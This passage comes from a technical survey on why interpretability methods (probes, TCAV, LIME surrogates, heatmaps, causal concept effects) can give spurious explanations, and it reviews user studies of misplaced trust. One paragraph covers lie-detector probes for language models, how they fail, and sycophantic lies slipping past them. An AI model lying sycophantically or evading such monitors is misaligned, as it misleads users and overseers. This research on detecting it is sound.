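Both rules classify a bar as red when the result is positive, and both classify all four bars correctly. The rule that uses only colour has a margin of 1. The rule $2c + o$ has a margin of $3/\sqrt{5}$, or about 1.34, which is the largest possible for a line through the origin. Training therefore selects the second rule, which gives orientation half as much weight as colour, even though including orientation does not improve accuracy. If the network's output increases with $o$ alone, the resulting colour vector has a TCAV score of 1 for the horizontal class.

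The general proof uses the same trade-off. Tilting the boundary by a small angle $t$ multiplies each example's distance from the concept-only boundary by $\cos t$, a loss roughly proportional to $t^2$. The tilt also adds a main-task term proportional to $\sin t$, or roughly $t$. For the nearest examples, this term is positive by assumption and outweighs the loss when $t$ is small. The other examples may move closer to the boundary, but they start farther away, so a small enough tilt does not make them the nearest.

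If the red vertical and green horizontal bars had colour values of 1 and −1 like the others, any tilt would bring two of the four bars closer to the boundary, so the best probe would use colour alone. Kumar and colleagues show that when the concept occupies a single coordinate, the probe tilts only if their condition on the nearest examples holds. This condition is easy to meet because real activations vary continuously, so one example is usually nearer to the boundary than all the rest, and some tilt will always move a single nearest example further away. If 90% of the examples follow the pattern in the data, the nearest one probably does too, and the probe tilts in the direction of the correlation.

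A feature's scale also matters. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite the quantity that a maximum-margin probe minimises as

$$\sum_k \frac{u_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the activations along direction $k$ and $u_k$ is the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. Weight on a high-variance direction costs less, so a confounded feature that produces large differences in the activations is especially likely to enter the probe. Networks often represent easily learned features with high variance, as Lampinen and colleagues found.

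Holstege and colleagues propose whitening the activations before fitting a probe, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. In a simulation, the spurious feature agreed with the label on 90% of the training examples and had five times the scale of the true one. Whitened probes stayed almost perfectly accurate on new data where the spurious feature was uncorrelated with the label, provided that there were fewer noise features than examples. The researchers also derive a formula for the probe's weights in large datasets with more noise features than examples. With the same settings, and with both features on a common scale, it gives about 0.97 for the true feature and 0.02 for the spurious one. Even this small spurious weight can affect a TCAV score, which counts only the sign of the model's sensitivity to the concept vector.

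### Removing a concept and watching accuracy

Some researchers test whether a network uses a concept by deleting the concept from its activations. They usually train a probe for the concept, remove the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction, and repeat this with new probes until none can detect the concept. In amnesic probing, they then measure the network's accuracy on its main task, and if it has dropped, they conclude that the network was using the concept.

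The inference fails when the probe leans. In the example with four bars, the first step removes the direction $2c + o$. What remains of the orientation activation is

$$o' = 0.8\,o - 0.4\,c$$

so a network that had ignored colour now responds to it. All four bars keep their correct classification. But a vivid red horizontal bar, with $c = 3$ and $o = 1$, now has an orientation value of −0.4, and the network calls it vertical. Accuracy falls, and the researcher concludes that the network used colour all along. A second removal step would leave nothing, since there were only two directions to begin with.

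Kumar and colleagues tested the procedure on classifiers that couldn't have learned to use the concept, because each was trained only on examples with the same value of it. In one task, the classifier detected number words in sentences, and the concept was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and it fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated.

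Stopping early did not avoid the problem. In one setting, where length and number words agreed on 80% of the examples, the procedure made the classifier depend more on sentence length, the concept it was supposed to remove. By the time accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25%, more than before any removal.

Three real datasets gave similar results. In one, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever contradiction and negation words were correlated, but not otherwise. On the number-word task, accuracy fell to 50% even without a correlation, so confounding can't be the only cause. Each removal step also shrinks the activations a little, and enough steps will destroy any information.

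Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that a removal method leaves such a clean classifier clean. They also propose a score for the probe itself, based on its accuracy on the exceptions, such as green horizontal bars. Let $A$ be that accuracy and $A^*$ the accuracy on the same examples of a probe trained with the main-task label held fixed. The score is

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{A}{A^*}\right|$$

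and a value near 0 suggests that the probe does not depend on the correlation. On the number-word task, the score rose close to 1 during the early removal steps.

### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes on correlated features alone to try to measure how much real probes rely on such features, which the lemma does not establish. They used ResNet50, a standard image network, and 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings.

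For each object, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then ran this probe on more images without the object until they had 50 false positives, images in which it wrongly detected the object. For horses, these might be pictures of empty pastures. Finally, they trained a second probe to separate the false positives from other images without the object, so none of its training images contained the object.

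On balanced test images, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes, which were trained without the object, averaged 74%. Guessing gives 50%, so the second probes achieved about three-quarters of the ordinary probes' improvement over chance. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. By comparison, the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

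These figures probably overstate how much the ordinary probes rely on spurious features. The ordinary probe selected the false positives, so the second probe had to learn a direction similar to the first probe's, whatever that direction represented. Some false positives may also share real parts with the object, as cows share legs and coats with horses. But other evidence suggests that the probes respond to an object's surroundings. Images generated to match the car probe contained road and vegetation, and the building probe often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because it was detecting open sky.

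Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that a linear rule could perfectly separate the training images for all 148 objects, because the activations had far more dimensions than there were images. Many directions fit such data equally well, so the choice among them depends on the training method. The lemma describes this situation, although real activations don't divide as neatly as it assumes.

They propose three kinds of measure to replace ordinary accuracy. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the background of each test image has given way to a random one without the object. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's output moves when a change to the image, such as a mirror flip or a new background, leaves the object in place:

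$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v \cdot \Delta a|}{\lVert \Delta a \rVert}$$

Here $v$ has length 1, and $\Delta a$ is the resulting change in the activations.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
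| Trained on object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Ordinary classifier, position ignored | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Trained on outlines, position ignored | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

With random backgrounds, the ordinary probe is barely better than guessing. Ordinary accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a probe, because the probe with the lowest ordinary accuracy has the second-highest hard accuracy. The fourth probe does better than the first on every measure because it gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image, and so has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns.

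Hard accuracy is the most informative of the three, but the network may represent a horse less clearly when it is pasted onto a random scene, because such images are unusual, and this could explain part of the drop. Even the probes trained on outlines reached only about 60%. The robustness score is harder to interpret because almost any two directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction would score about 0.99 without representing anything.

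### Entangled concepts

The label on a concept vector comes from the analyst's examples, and the vector may represent more than the label indicates. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, give a formal definition. A vector $v_1$ for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

$$a^+ \cdot v_1 > a^- \cdot v_1$$

for every activation $a^+$ from an image that contains the second concept and every activation $a^-$ from an image that doesn't. In other words, the vector for the first concept also works as a perfect detector of the second.

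Researchers generated images of coloured, textured shapes and trained a separate network on each of three versions of the data. When colour and shape were independent, the concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When every red shape was a triangle but triangles also came in other colours, the vectors were slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated estimates of a single concept. The red vector also tended to point away from the blue and green vectors, so it represented "not blue" and "not green" as well as "red".

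In the second version, one of the network's tasks was to detect striped triangles. The TCAV scores were high for stripes and triangles, as they should have been, but also for red. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used colour. This is weaker evidence than the bar experiment. TCAV measures sensitivity rather than accuracy, and a network could be slightly sensitive to red and still classify every image correctly. Recolouring the triangles would have shown whether the network used colour.

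Nicolson and colleagues advise analysts to check whether the similarities between the vectors of related concepts make sense, and to compute TCAV scores at several layers because the scores can conflict. In a ResNet-50, their probes for stripes were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested, yet the TCAV score at only one late layer indicated that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely. High accuracy at a layer showed that the network represented stripes there, but it didn't show which of the conflicting scores to believe.

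In a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, probes for medical signs were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random images, and 60–75% accurate when they were images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. Probes for possible confounders, such as a ruler in the picture, were 80–90% accurate. Ranking concepts by probe accuracy would therefore have put the ruler above the medical signs, regardless of which features the network used to detect melanoma.

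*ICON decomposition* (2026) traces such false positives to the fact that probes and concept vectors decode only one concept at a time. It can help to take all the examples for a concept vector from a single class, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends. An analyst with the bar images would train the colour probe only on horizontal bars, so that orientation could not help separate red from green. This works if the red and green examples are otherwise typical of the class. It also requires some green horizontal bars and an analyst who already suspects the correlation, as does giving exceptions more weight when fitting a surrogate.

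Language-model probes meant to detect truth or lying also depend on what else varied in their training data. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on pairs of answers in which the true one broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. All but one usually ranked the false answer as more truthful. A new probe, whose training data included cases where truth and obedience conflicted, ranked every pair correctly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early-layer probes trained on plain statements reversed true and false on negated ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on other kinds of truth missed sycophantic lies, but probes trained on all the kinds together worked well on each.

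### Scoring concept explanations by their outputs

Other methods don't require the analyst to name a concept in advance. They group or factorise the network's activations to find directions, then give each direction an importance score for each class. People see example images for each direction and work out what it means. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, examined how researchers had judged whether such explanations were faithful. (This is a different Kumar from the one who proved the margin lemma.)

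An explanation of this kind needs a surrogate to turn its concepts back into the network's outputs, and earlier evaluations had used complicated ones. One of them trained a small neural network for the purpose, so a good score could reflect what that network had learned and not what the reader saw. Kumar and Ahuja replaced these with a plain weighted sum, which they call Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF:

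$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the image, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for class $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted output for that class. The comparison covers the outputs for all classes, not just the top one. One measure is the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes.

To test the measures themselves, they started from a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the network's last layer. They first replaced the importance scores with random numbers, then did the same to the directions. The score from a sound measure should get worse at each step.

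| Explanation | ICE measure: same top class | ConceptSHAP measure: same top class | SURF: same top class | SURF: misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importance scores | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random directions and scores | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The ICE measure did not change when the importance scores became random, because its surrogate never uses them. The ConceptSHAP measure, which includes the small neural network, gave the random explanation a much better score than the perfect one. SURF's misplaced probability rose at each step, but its agreement on the top class hardly fell when the importance scores became random, which illustrates how little this common form of fidelity can detect.

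Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven existing methods on a network that sorts photographs into about 100 kinds of object. Four matched the network's top class on at least 98.9% of images, but their misplaced probability ranged from 0.195 to 0.628. The method with the lowest value used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild the activations from a small number of active features.

SURF works only at the last layer, where the outputs are weighted sums of the activations. Even a perfect score there would not show that people had named the directions correctly. They might call a direction "red" because all its example images show red bars, when it represents horizontal bars.

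## Why people find these explanations convincing

People can misread a surrogate in the same way they can misname a direction from its example images, because a wrong interpretation can fit every example they see.

Suppose a reader checks the rule "red means fire engine" against ten of the collection's 1,000 photographs and the target model's output for each. Only 2% of the photographs break the rule, so there is an 82% chance that all ten fit it. The rule would then pass the reader's test, even though the target model responds only to the ladder. A rule about ladders would also pass, but the reader would have to think of it to test it.

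Colour is also easy to see and takes one word to name, whereas the actual rule of the two-patch model takes a sentence to state, and neither patch looks informative by itself. Readers often also know a reason why the confounded feature should matter. Fire engines are red, so a model that uses colour sounds sensible.

Readers can't inspect the model's computation, so they tend to judge an explanation by whether it sounds right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how language models explain their own answers, warns that high plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness to the model's computation.

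People can predict a model's answers well while misunderstanding how it reaches them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people a series of curves that a simulated classifier had sorted into two classes. Each curve had a highlighted stretch that supposedly showed what the classifier had used. Depending on the participant's group, the highlight overlapped with the stretch the classifier had actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants guessed the class of 20 curves, seeing the classifier's answer after each guess, then guessed 20 more without feedback.

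Participants predicted the classifier less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. But some who predicted it accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what it used, much as a surrogate can have high fidelity and a spurious rule. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. These last two findings come from exploratory analyses, and the highlighting imitated a heatmap, not a fitted surrogate.

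### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known user study of a surrogate comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of those predictions.

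| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations led most students to the right conclusion. However, no group saw a wrong explanation, so the study can't show whether the students would have noticed one. Suppose the classifier had instead responded to thick winter fur, which only the animals in snow had. The ten predictions would have been the same, and a surrogate that highlighted the snow would have been spurious. The students would have had just as much reason to believe that explanation, because the snow would still have accounted for both mistakes.

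*LIMEtree* (2020) raises doubts about the husky picture. LIME can hide a patch by filling it with its average colour, but snow hidden this way still looks like snow. Filling the patches with black instead produced a different explanation. The classifier's behaviour on the 60 further photographs is therefore better evidence than the highlighted patches that it relied on a snowy or light background.

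In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, crowd workers improved the classifier that had relied on the word "Posting". They marked words in LIME's explanations that seemed irrelevant to religion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. With the better of two methods for choosing which messages to show, workers removed an average of 200 words, 174 of which were chosen by at least half of them. Ribeiro and colleagues read this agreement as a sign that the workers were converging on similar, correct models. It also shows that the workers had similar ideas about which words concern religion. They could use those ideas to recognise a bad feature, but not to determine whether the classifier used it.

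### Law students and a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested wrong explanations on people, using a bail model that relied on race and gender and three surrogates that imitated it with over 97% fidelity. Most of the 47 law students they had consulted about the features wanted race and gender left out.

In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the surrogates, chosen at random. Lakkaraju and Bastani told them that the explanations were correlational, not causal, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

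| What the student saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail and court records | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with all four features | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of them | No | No | 70% |
| Surrogate with the records only | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had about ten students, so one answer changes a percentage by about ten points. The jump from 10% to 70% is too large for one or two students to explain, but they could explain the difference between 70% and 88%. The paper's headline figure, that the last surrogate made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, depends on a baseline in which about one student trusted it.

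The students' written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules. They judged the surrogate as if it were the model. They did this despite a warning about correlation, but every student received the warning, so we can't tell whether it had some effect.

These surrogates made a biased model look acceptable. A surrogate that wrongly names race would probably make people distrust a model that ignores race. The 10% figure fits that expectation, but the model in this study did use race, so the students who rejected the model were right.

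Lakkaraju and Bastani let the remaining six students explore different surrogates of the model interactively, for instance by asking for separate rules for each race. Only one trusted the model. This is encouraging, but the group was very small, and the approach works only if the user thinks to ask about the right feature.

People can also invent a spurious explanation when everything they see is accurate. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. They asked 83 people to review eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile and the model's prediction. A second also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. The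 study tested explanatory dashboards, not surrogate models.

Participants given the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also reported more trust than those given the least. No participant correctly identified which features the model used, and only three came close. Correll and colleagues had listed every feature in the data, which encouraged participants to assume that the model used them all. The model's 93.7% accuracy also sounded better than it was, since predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

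### Heatmaps of faulty models

Many other studies of whether explanations expose a model's faults use heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model's output. A common type needs no surrogate model and is computed from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes slightly.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, predictions and one of three types of gradient-based heatmap. They rated their willingness to recommend the model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

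For a sound model, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for the three types of heatmap. For a model that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said the second model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. A model that relies on a confounded feature usually predicts correctly, so people see few such errors.

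LIME and KernelSHAP, which do fit surrogates, appeared only in the study's computational tests. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use them. Both surrogate methods gave weight to the background, as they should have. But this test included no network that ignored the background, so it could not show whether the methods would give a spurious explanation for one.

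Ribeiro and colleagues' own test of LIME has a similar gap. They used LIME to explain simple text classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any prediction, and it recovered over 90% of those words. That figure doesn't account for words that LIME named but the classifier ignored.

### The false-alarm measure

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, included models that ignore the misleading feature. They added one of three artefacts to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They classed a model as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the artefact's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

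Let $x$ be an image with the artefact, $E_{\text{normal}}(x)$ and $E_{\text{spurious}}(x)$ the heatmaps for the two models, and $m$ an ideal heatmap that marks only the artefact. With $S$ as a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images, the false-alarm measure and its variant are

$$\text{FAM} = S\bigl(E_{\text{normal}}(x),\, E_{\text{spurious}}(x)\bigr), \qquad \text{FAM-GT} = S\bigl(E_{\text{normal}}(x),\, m\bigr)$$

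A high value means the heatmap could lead someone to think the normal model relies on the artefact. The same comparison with $m$ for the spurious model, $S(E_{\text{spurious}}(x), m)$, measures correct detection. The table gives both comparisons for the tag.

| Task | Does the model rely on the tag? | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | Yes | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
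| Age from hand X-rays | No | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | Yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | No | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Yes | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | No | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag almost as clearly for models that did not rely on it as for models that did. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal tag heatmap better when the model did not rely on the tag. All four methods are gradient-based, so the table gives no direct evidence about LIME. Some of the marking may be correct, because a tag can slightly shift a normal model's output without changing the predicted class.

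TCAV produced fewer false alarms in these tests, but this does not hold for every dataset, since it gave a score of 1.0 to bar colour, which the network ignored.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. They warned some participants that the model might rely on a misleading signal. The study included SmoothGrad, TCAV and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives median ratings.

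| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Among people who weren't warned, each type of explanation still lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, but influence functions lowered the normal model's rating by the same amount, so they seem to have made people warier of models in general. Adebayo and colleagues estimated influence using a linear model trained to imitate the network, so this method did involve a surrogate. The surrogate's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

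A study of language models also suggests that telling people what might be wrong helps. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that reasoning traces and ordinary explanations could make wrong answers harder to spot. Explanations that argued both for and against an answer produced the least false trust. However, the participants were judging whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can still come with a spurious explanation.

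### A classifier in place of the human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. They made ideal heatmaps that marked the artefact for a spurious model and the object for a normal one. These heatmaps should have had a low false-alarm score, but they scored 0.990, close to the 0.996 for heatmaps of pure noise.

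This is a serious objection to reading the scores on a fixed scale. It weakens Adebayo and colleagues' own results less, because two random images in their setup had a similarity close to zero. The comparison between models that do and do not rely on the tag also doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test, the Explainer Divergence Score. For each artefact, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then used explanations from 70 of each to train a second classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a model that relied on the artefact. The score is the second classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

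Integrated Gradients heatmaps scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one set of simple shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on another. Methods based on influential training images and on extracted concepts also scored above 0.5. Some explanations exposed the model even when the image contained no artefact and a person could see nothing unusual in the heatmap.

So explanations can contain evidence that a model relies on an artefact, even when people miss it. But the second classifier had learned from a large collection of models already labelled as spurious or normal for that artefact, and an analyst with one unfamiliar model has no such collection. The classifier could also use any difference between the two groups' heatmaps. If the heatmaps highlighted the artefact for both kinds of model but differed enough elsewhere, a classifier could still tell them apart, while a human reader would get a false alarm about the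 normal models. None of the methods in this study was a surrogate method like LIME.

### Watermarks and brightness

Heatmaps may mark an artefact that a model does not use, just because the artefact stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026) with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second, half of each class had one, so the watermark did not predict the class. A third had no watermarks. The researchers trained networks on each version and applied five heatmap methods to test images with and without the watermark.

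The first group of networks had learned to use the watermark. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class. Yet in all three groups, the watermark's location received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of a watermark explained 42% to 72% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method and the networks compared. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%.

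Clark and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training. In another test, they reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high values, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area in images without the watermark.

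These results show that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a network learned to use it as a clue to the class. They do not show that all the highlighting was spurious, because a network's output can depend on a watermark that is unrelated to the class. A network trained on the second version may have learned to subtract the watermark to classify the animal underneath. Watermarks also affected the outputs of networks trained without them, whose performance on the balanced images fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared.

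Bright, sharp-edged features also attract people's attention, which may make heatmaps that highlight them seem more convincing than they should. Clark and colleagues suggest that some apparent successes of heatmaps, such as marking brain lesions, may partly reflect how much the lesions stand out. They did not test LIME, which bases its weights on changes in the model's output and so would not give a patch weight just for being bright.

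## Changing the feature and watching the model

An analyst who can query the target model can test an explanation rather than judge it by inspection. If the explanation is that the model calls vehicles fire engines because they are red, the analyst can edit a photograph of a fire engine to make the engine white, leave the rest unchanged and run the model again. This separates the effect of colour from the effect of the ladder, which more photographs from the same source would rarely do.

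### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues, who used this check to show that a network ignored the colour of bars, define the causal concept effect of a feature $C$ on a target model $f$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

Here $I$ is an image and $f(I)$ is the model's output for it. $C$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, $g$ is the process that produces images from their features, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is an average over those images. The expression $do(C=1)$ means setting the feature to "present" in every image and leaving the other features as they were. Without the $do$, the formula would compare images that already have the feature with images that don't, and those images may differ in other ways.

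In the two-patch example, the target model compares the patches and ignores the colour of the frame, so $f = -p_1p_2$. Let $C=1$ stand for a red frame. If the analyst paints every frame red, the patches still match half the time and the average output is 0. Painting every frame blue also gives an average of 0, so the effect of colour is $0 - 0 = 0$. Without intervention, the average output is 0.8 for images with red frames and −0.8 for images with blue ones. The linear surrogate predicts this difference of 1.6, since its colour weight is 0.8 and $c$ changes by 2.

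The causal concept effect of each patch is also 0. Turning the first patch from black to white, for example, raises the output by 2 in half the images and lowers it by 2 in the other half, so the changes cancel. *CEBaB* (2022) defines an individual effect as the change in output for a single input. Averaging the absolute values of these effects avoids the cancellation and gives 2 for each patch and 0 for colour.

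The result also depends on which inputs the analyst changes. Suppose a model answers "fire engine" if a vehicle is red or has a ladder. Repainting a red fire engine white doesn't change the answer, because it still has a ladder, but repainting an ambulance red does. An analyst who tested only fire engines would wrongly conclude that the model ignores colour.

### Features that cannot change alone

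The definition assumes that someone can change one feature without changing any other. Goyal and colleagues point out that this may fail when features are mutually exclusive. It also fails when one feature is calculated from others, as a patient's body mass index can't change while height and weight stay the same. In photographs, changing only one feature is often difficult in practice. To test whether a classifier of doctors uses gender, an editor would have to replace each man with a woman dressed and positioned the same way.

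If the other features change as they would in the world, the test no longer shows whether the model itself uses the feature. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built texts such as CVs from an explicit causal graph, with a language model writing each text from the values of its features. When they change one feature, every feature it influences in the graph changes too, and the language model writes a new text. Because they know the whole process, they can calculate exactly how much a target model's output changes, so this is a good benchmark for methods that estimate such effects. But suppose that race influences education in the graph and that a target model uses only education. Changing race would then change the model's output, even though the model does not use race. To show that an explanation based on race is spurious, the analyst has to hold education fixed.

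Even an edit that changes only one feature may produce an input unlike anything in the training data, as random perturbation often does. If a badly blended patch of white paint changes the model's output, for example, the analyst might wrongly attribute the change to colour.

### Editing with a generative model

Making realistic edits to photographs usually requires a generative model, which has also learned from photographs and may have learned the same correlation. Suppose it adds a ladder whenever it makes a vehicle red. A target model that responds only to the ladder will then change its output, and the test will appear to confirm the spurious explanation that the model responds to the color red.

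Goyal and colleagues took this risk with a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image into a short code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. They trained the decoder to take the class label and the value of the tested feature as separate inputs, so they could change the feature and keep the rest.

They estimated the effect in two ways. The decoder-only method draws a random code, decodes it once with the feature and once without, and compares the target model's two outputs. The encoder-decoder method encodes a real image, decodes it with the feature switched, and compares the target model's outputs for the new image and the original. Both methods average over many images.

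The table compares the estimates with a reference effect. Goyal and colleagues controlled how the images of bars, coloured digits and the room photographs were made, so they could calculate the true effect for these three. The last column gives the difference in average output without any intervention.

| Images and tested feature | Share with the feature in each class | Reference effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | No intervention |
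|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, colour | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, colour | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, colour | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Digits, colour | strongest link | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
| Digits, colour | weakest link | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 |
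| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |

On the three datasets with known effects, the decoder-only estimates were never off by more than about 0.06. The encoder-decoder estimates were often about half the true effect for bars and rooms, possibly because the encoder-decoder method compares a real image with a generated one. The decoder-only method compares two generated images, so flaws they share may cancel out.

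The results on faces are weaker evidence. Goyal and colleagues could not calculate a true effect for them, so they used StarGAN, another generative model, as the reference, and it may have inherited the same correlations. Both the reference and the encoder-decoder method switch hair colour in real images, which may be why their results agree so closely.

A larger gap is that the comparisons include no case with both a strong correlation and an effect of zero, which is the typical situation for a spurious explanation. The only comparison with a known effect of zero uses the mild 60–40 split. Goyal and colleagues report no VAE estimate for the bars with a 90–10 split, where the network ignored colour. Still, the VAE's decoder-only estimate for the 99–1 bars was 0.59, not 1.00, which shows that the VAE did not simply reproduce the correlation.

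Goyal and colleagues also propose two checks for when the true effect is unknown. The first is to treat the class label itself as the feature, which should have a large effect. On the digits, it had an effect of 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The second is to add a random dummy feature, which should have no effect, and its estimated effect was 0.003. They acknowledge that passing these checks does not make an estimate correct. The dummy feature is independent of everything else, so the second check cannot show whether the VAE has inherited a correlation.

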